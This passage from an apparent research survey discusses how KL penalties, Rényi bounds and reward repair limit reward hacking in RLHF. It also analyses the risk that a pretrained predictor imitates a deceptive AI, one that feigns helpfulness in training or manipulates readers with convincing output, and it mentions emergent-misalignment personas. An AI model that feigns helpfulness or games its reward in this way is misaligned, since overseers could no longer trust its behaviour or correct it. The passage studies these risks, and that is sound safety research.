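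The title "Catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the reward grows without limit while the true value gets no better than the base's. The word can mislead, because the theorem does not show that the model does anything dangerous. If the base is safe but not very helpful, the fine-tuned model could still be not very helpful and give a few very strange answers.

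Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the rewards appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

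So the most extreme failure seems unlikely with reward models like these, and it can't happen if the reward has an upper limit. The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of true value is harder to defend. Earlier work found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the two are related. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

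*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL limit with a Rényi limit of order above 1. It proves that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi limit caps how much the average reward can rise. The gain from choosing the best of n answers is also capped. The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and created heavy tails artificially by raising rewards to powers of up to 10. Higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the reward inflation and, compared with KL, brought the training reward closer to a stronger reward model's scores.

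The Rényi solution does not have the Bayesian form. It gives zero probability to every answer whose reward is below a threshold, and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by a power of the amount by which its reward exceeds that threshold. It can therefore remove a behaviour completely, which the KL solution never does.

### Repairing the reward instead

The *Wasserstein* paper points out that a KL limit does not correct a bad reward, because the model still maximises the wrong quantity, only within a smaller region. The paper favours correcting the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives some evidence for this approach. A KL penalty made the trained model much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, but with a reward model designed to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, training worked better without the penalty, even though the model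 ended up far from where it started.

Staying close to the pretrained model is thus not the only way to get good results from a flawed reward. But these comparisons measured which model gave better answers overall, so they are better evidence about average quality than about rare disasters. A cautious reward model can also be wrong about situations its makers never considered, where staying close to the pretrained model would be most useful.

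*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, however, that penalizing a model for departing from a reference model gets near the best true performance only if the reference or the reward is already good enough. If the reference is poor, a strong penalty preserves its faults, while a weak one lets the model exploit flaws in the reward.

### When a good predictor predicts a dangerous AI

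*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a concern about premise 1 that would apply even if the base were an excellent predictor. It considers text written only by humans fairly safe to imitate, even when the humans are unusual, but does not extend this judgement to text written by AIs. As AI systems improve, a predictor should attribute more and more of the best work to them. For example, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

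The risk that a pretrained model will imitate a deceptive AI is greatest when developers ask for something that people are unlikely to produce. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance to people solving a certain research problem this year. It also assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to a deceptive AI already existing, and a 50% chance that such an AI would publish a convincing solution to manipulate readers. By these estimates, a published solution is five times as likely to come from the deceptive AI as from people. An ordinary news article is still far more likely to have a human author, because people are almost certain to write one.

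The training text need not contain any writing by such an AI, because the model only has to treat such writing as possible. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares it to a human researcher trying to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, and says it would be unwise to trust that researcher's advice.

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness could select either a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. If both give the same answers in training, they earn the same reward, and the Bayesian update doesn't change their relative odds from pretraining. The failure would appear only in unusual contexts, where the pretence no longer served its purpose.

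*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers several remedies and finds problems with each:

- Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model to predict only human authors. But any text that slips through weakens the lesson, and a malign AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants.
- Asking about a world with fewer AIs, for instance after a disaster has destroyed chip factories, lowers the chance of an AI author. It can't lower it below the chance that a dangerous AI already exists and has faked the evidence.
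- Training only on older text avoids most of the problem but gives up a lot of useful data.
- Asking only for work that people could plausibly have done is safer, but gives up the superhuman abilities that many developers want.

The strength of this argument depends on whether fine-tuned models work as predictors of the world, and the evidence on speaker conditioning supports only a loose version of that view. There is little direct evidence for the argument. Claude Opus 4 named its paperclip goal only after words that presupposed a secret goal, and that case does not show a model giving worse advice because it inferred that a superintelligence was speaking. The argument is more useful as a reason to check what a model infers from an unusual request than as a prediction of what current models will do.

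### What a human-derived prior still offers

When an agent starts from random weights and learns only from reward, nothing in its training pushes it to act in ways people understand. A pretrained model starts with human language and concepts, and its failures often have a familiar form. The persona behind emergent misalignment, for example, resembles a stock villain. Even the silent teacher's strategy was obvious from its transcripts. People can look for failures they can imagine, and Amram's results suggest that a base model can help detect a speaker's hidden intentions.

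This advantage is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A proper test would train two agents to the same score on a task with known loopholes, one from a pretrained model and one from random weights, and check whether reviewers could spot cheating more easily in the first. Pretraining also carries a risk, because human text teaches a model how people lie and manipulate each other, which a Go program trained from scratch doesn't learn. A pretrained model's behaviour may also become less familiar if long reinforcement learning takes it far from its base.

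Developers can also improve the prior by adding or removing pretraining documents, as *Alignment Pretraining* and *Deep Ignorance* did. How much this helps against rare events depends on the training that follows. If that training reaches the Bayesian optimum for a reward with an upper limit, making a catastrophe 1,000 times less likely in the base lowers its odds in the finished model by the same factor. If an optimiser can instead use 10 nats of KL divergence to make the catastrophe more likely, the same improvement lowers its worst-case probability only from 76% to 52%. A better prior therefore helps most when developers also limit the probability ratios between the finished model and the base, or correct the reward.
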